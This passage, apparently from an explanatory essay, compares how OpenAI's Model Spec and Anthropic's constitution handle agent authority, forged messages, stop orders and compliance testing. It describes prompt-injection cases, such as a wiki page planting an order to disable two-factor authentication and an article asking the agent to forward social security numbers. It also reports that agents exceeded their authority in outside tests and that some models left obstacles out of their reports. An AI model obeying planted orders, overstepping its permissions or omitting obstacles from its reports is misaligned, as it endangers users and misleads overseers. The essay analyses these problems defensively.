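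Mid-task messages may also be forged. By default, the Model Spec gives no authority to web pages, files, tool results or quoted text, so an agent shouldn't obey an order planted in any of them. There are exceptions, because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, and the page includes an order to switch off two-factor authentication. The agent should ask about that order before doing anything. In another, the user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search their email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The agent should help with the article and ask whether the user intended the request.

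Those forgeries are easy to spot because the request is outrageous. A message such as "The client has moved the meeting to Leeds, please rebook" is harder, because the text doesn't show who typed it. The application labels each message as coming from the user or from a tool, so if a thief is logged in to the user's account, the thief's messages are labelled as the user's. The login system has to verify identity, or it has to be checked through a second channel such as a phone call. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 edition is that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so don't teach how to handle difficult cases.

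How an agent should treat a doubtful message depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an unnecessary pause wastes \$50, and carrying on after a genuine order to stop does \$10,000 of damage. The agent should stop if the chance that the order is genuine is above 0.5%. If the message is instead a request to pay out \$10,000, and a call to the specifier costs \$20, the agent should make the call if the chance of forgery is above 0.2%. In most tasks, therefore, many people should be able to stop an agent, but very few should be able to widen its permission. The exceptions are steps that are dangerous to interrupt, where someone could do harm with a false order to stop.

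Similarly, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic don't want Claude to obey whatever individual users say. But even when Claude is confident that it is right, they don't want it to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action. The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a principle that models should co-operate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

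### Whether the models comply

Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Training may lag behind it, miss unusual situations, or teach a model to do the right thing for the wrong reason. OpenAI lists respecting scopes of autonomy among the skills that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on. When it released the October 2026 edition of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

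OpenAI has published one broad test of how well its models follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used language models to help write 596 short conversations, each testing one clause of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so it may have scored highest partly because it favored answers like its own, although the researchers checked the grading criteria against human labels.

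These percentages are almost no help in judging how a model handles long tasks, because the test covers only text conversations. A short conversation can show whether a model proposes a sensible scope, but not whether it stops 24 hours later with the hotel still unbooked. OpenAI uses other, internal tests to measure behaviour in agentic settings.

In outside tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents often exceeded their authority, although the researchers weren't checking compliance with either document. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol sometimes left obstacles out of their reports, which conflicts with the 2025 Spec's rule that a model should be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction.

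In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should describe how they make their models follow these documents and report how well they succeed. A useful test of the shutdown timer would be simple to build. Researchers could give an agent a job that takes longer than its permission lasts, make the user unreachable, and count the actions the agent takes after the permission expires. They could then forge a message renewing the permission and see whether the agent accepts it.

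OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes safeguards beyond the model itself for always-on agents. Users define what the agents may do on their own, and a separate check runs before the agents act. Because these agents take on continuing responsibilities, permissions that expired daily would defeat much of their purpose. Giving each responsibility its own time limit would make more sense, perhaps a month for sorting newsletters and a day for spending money.
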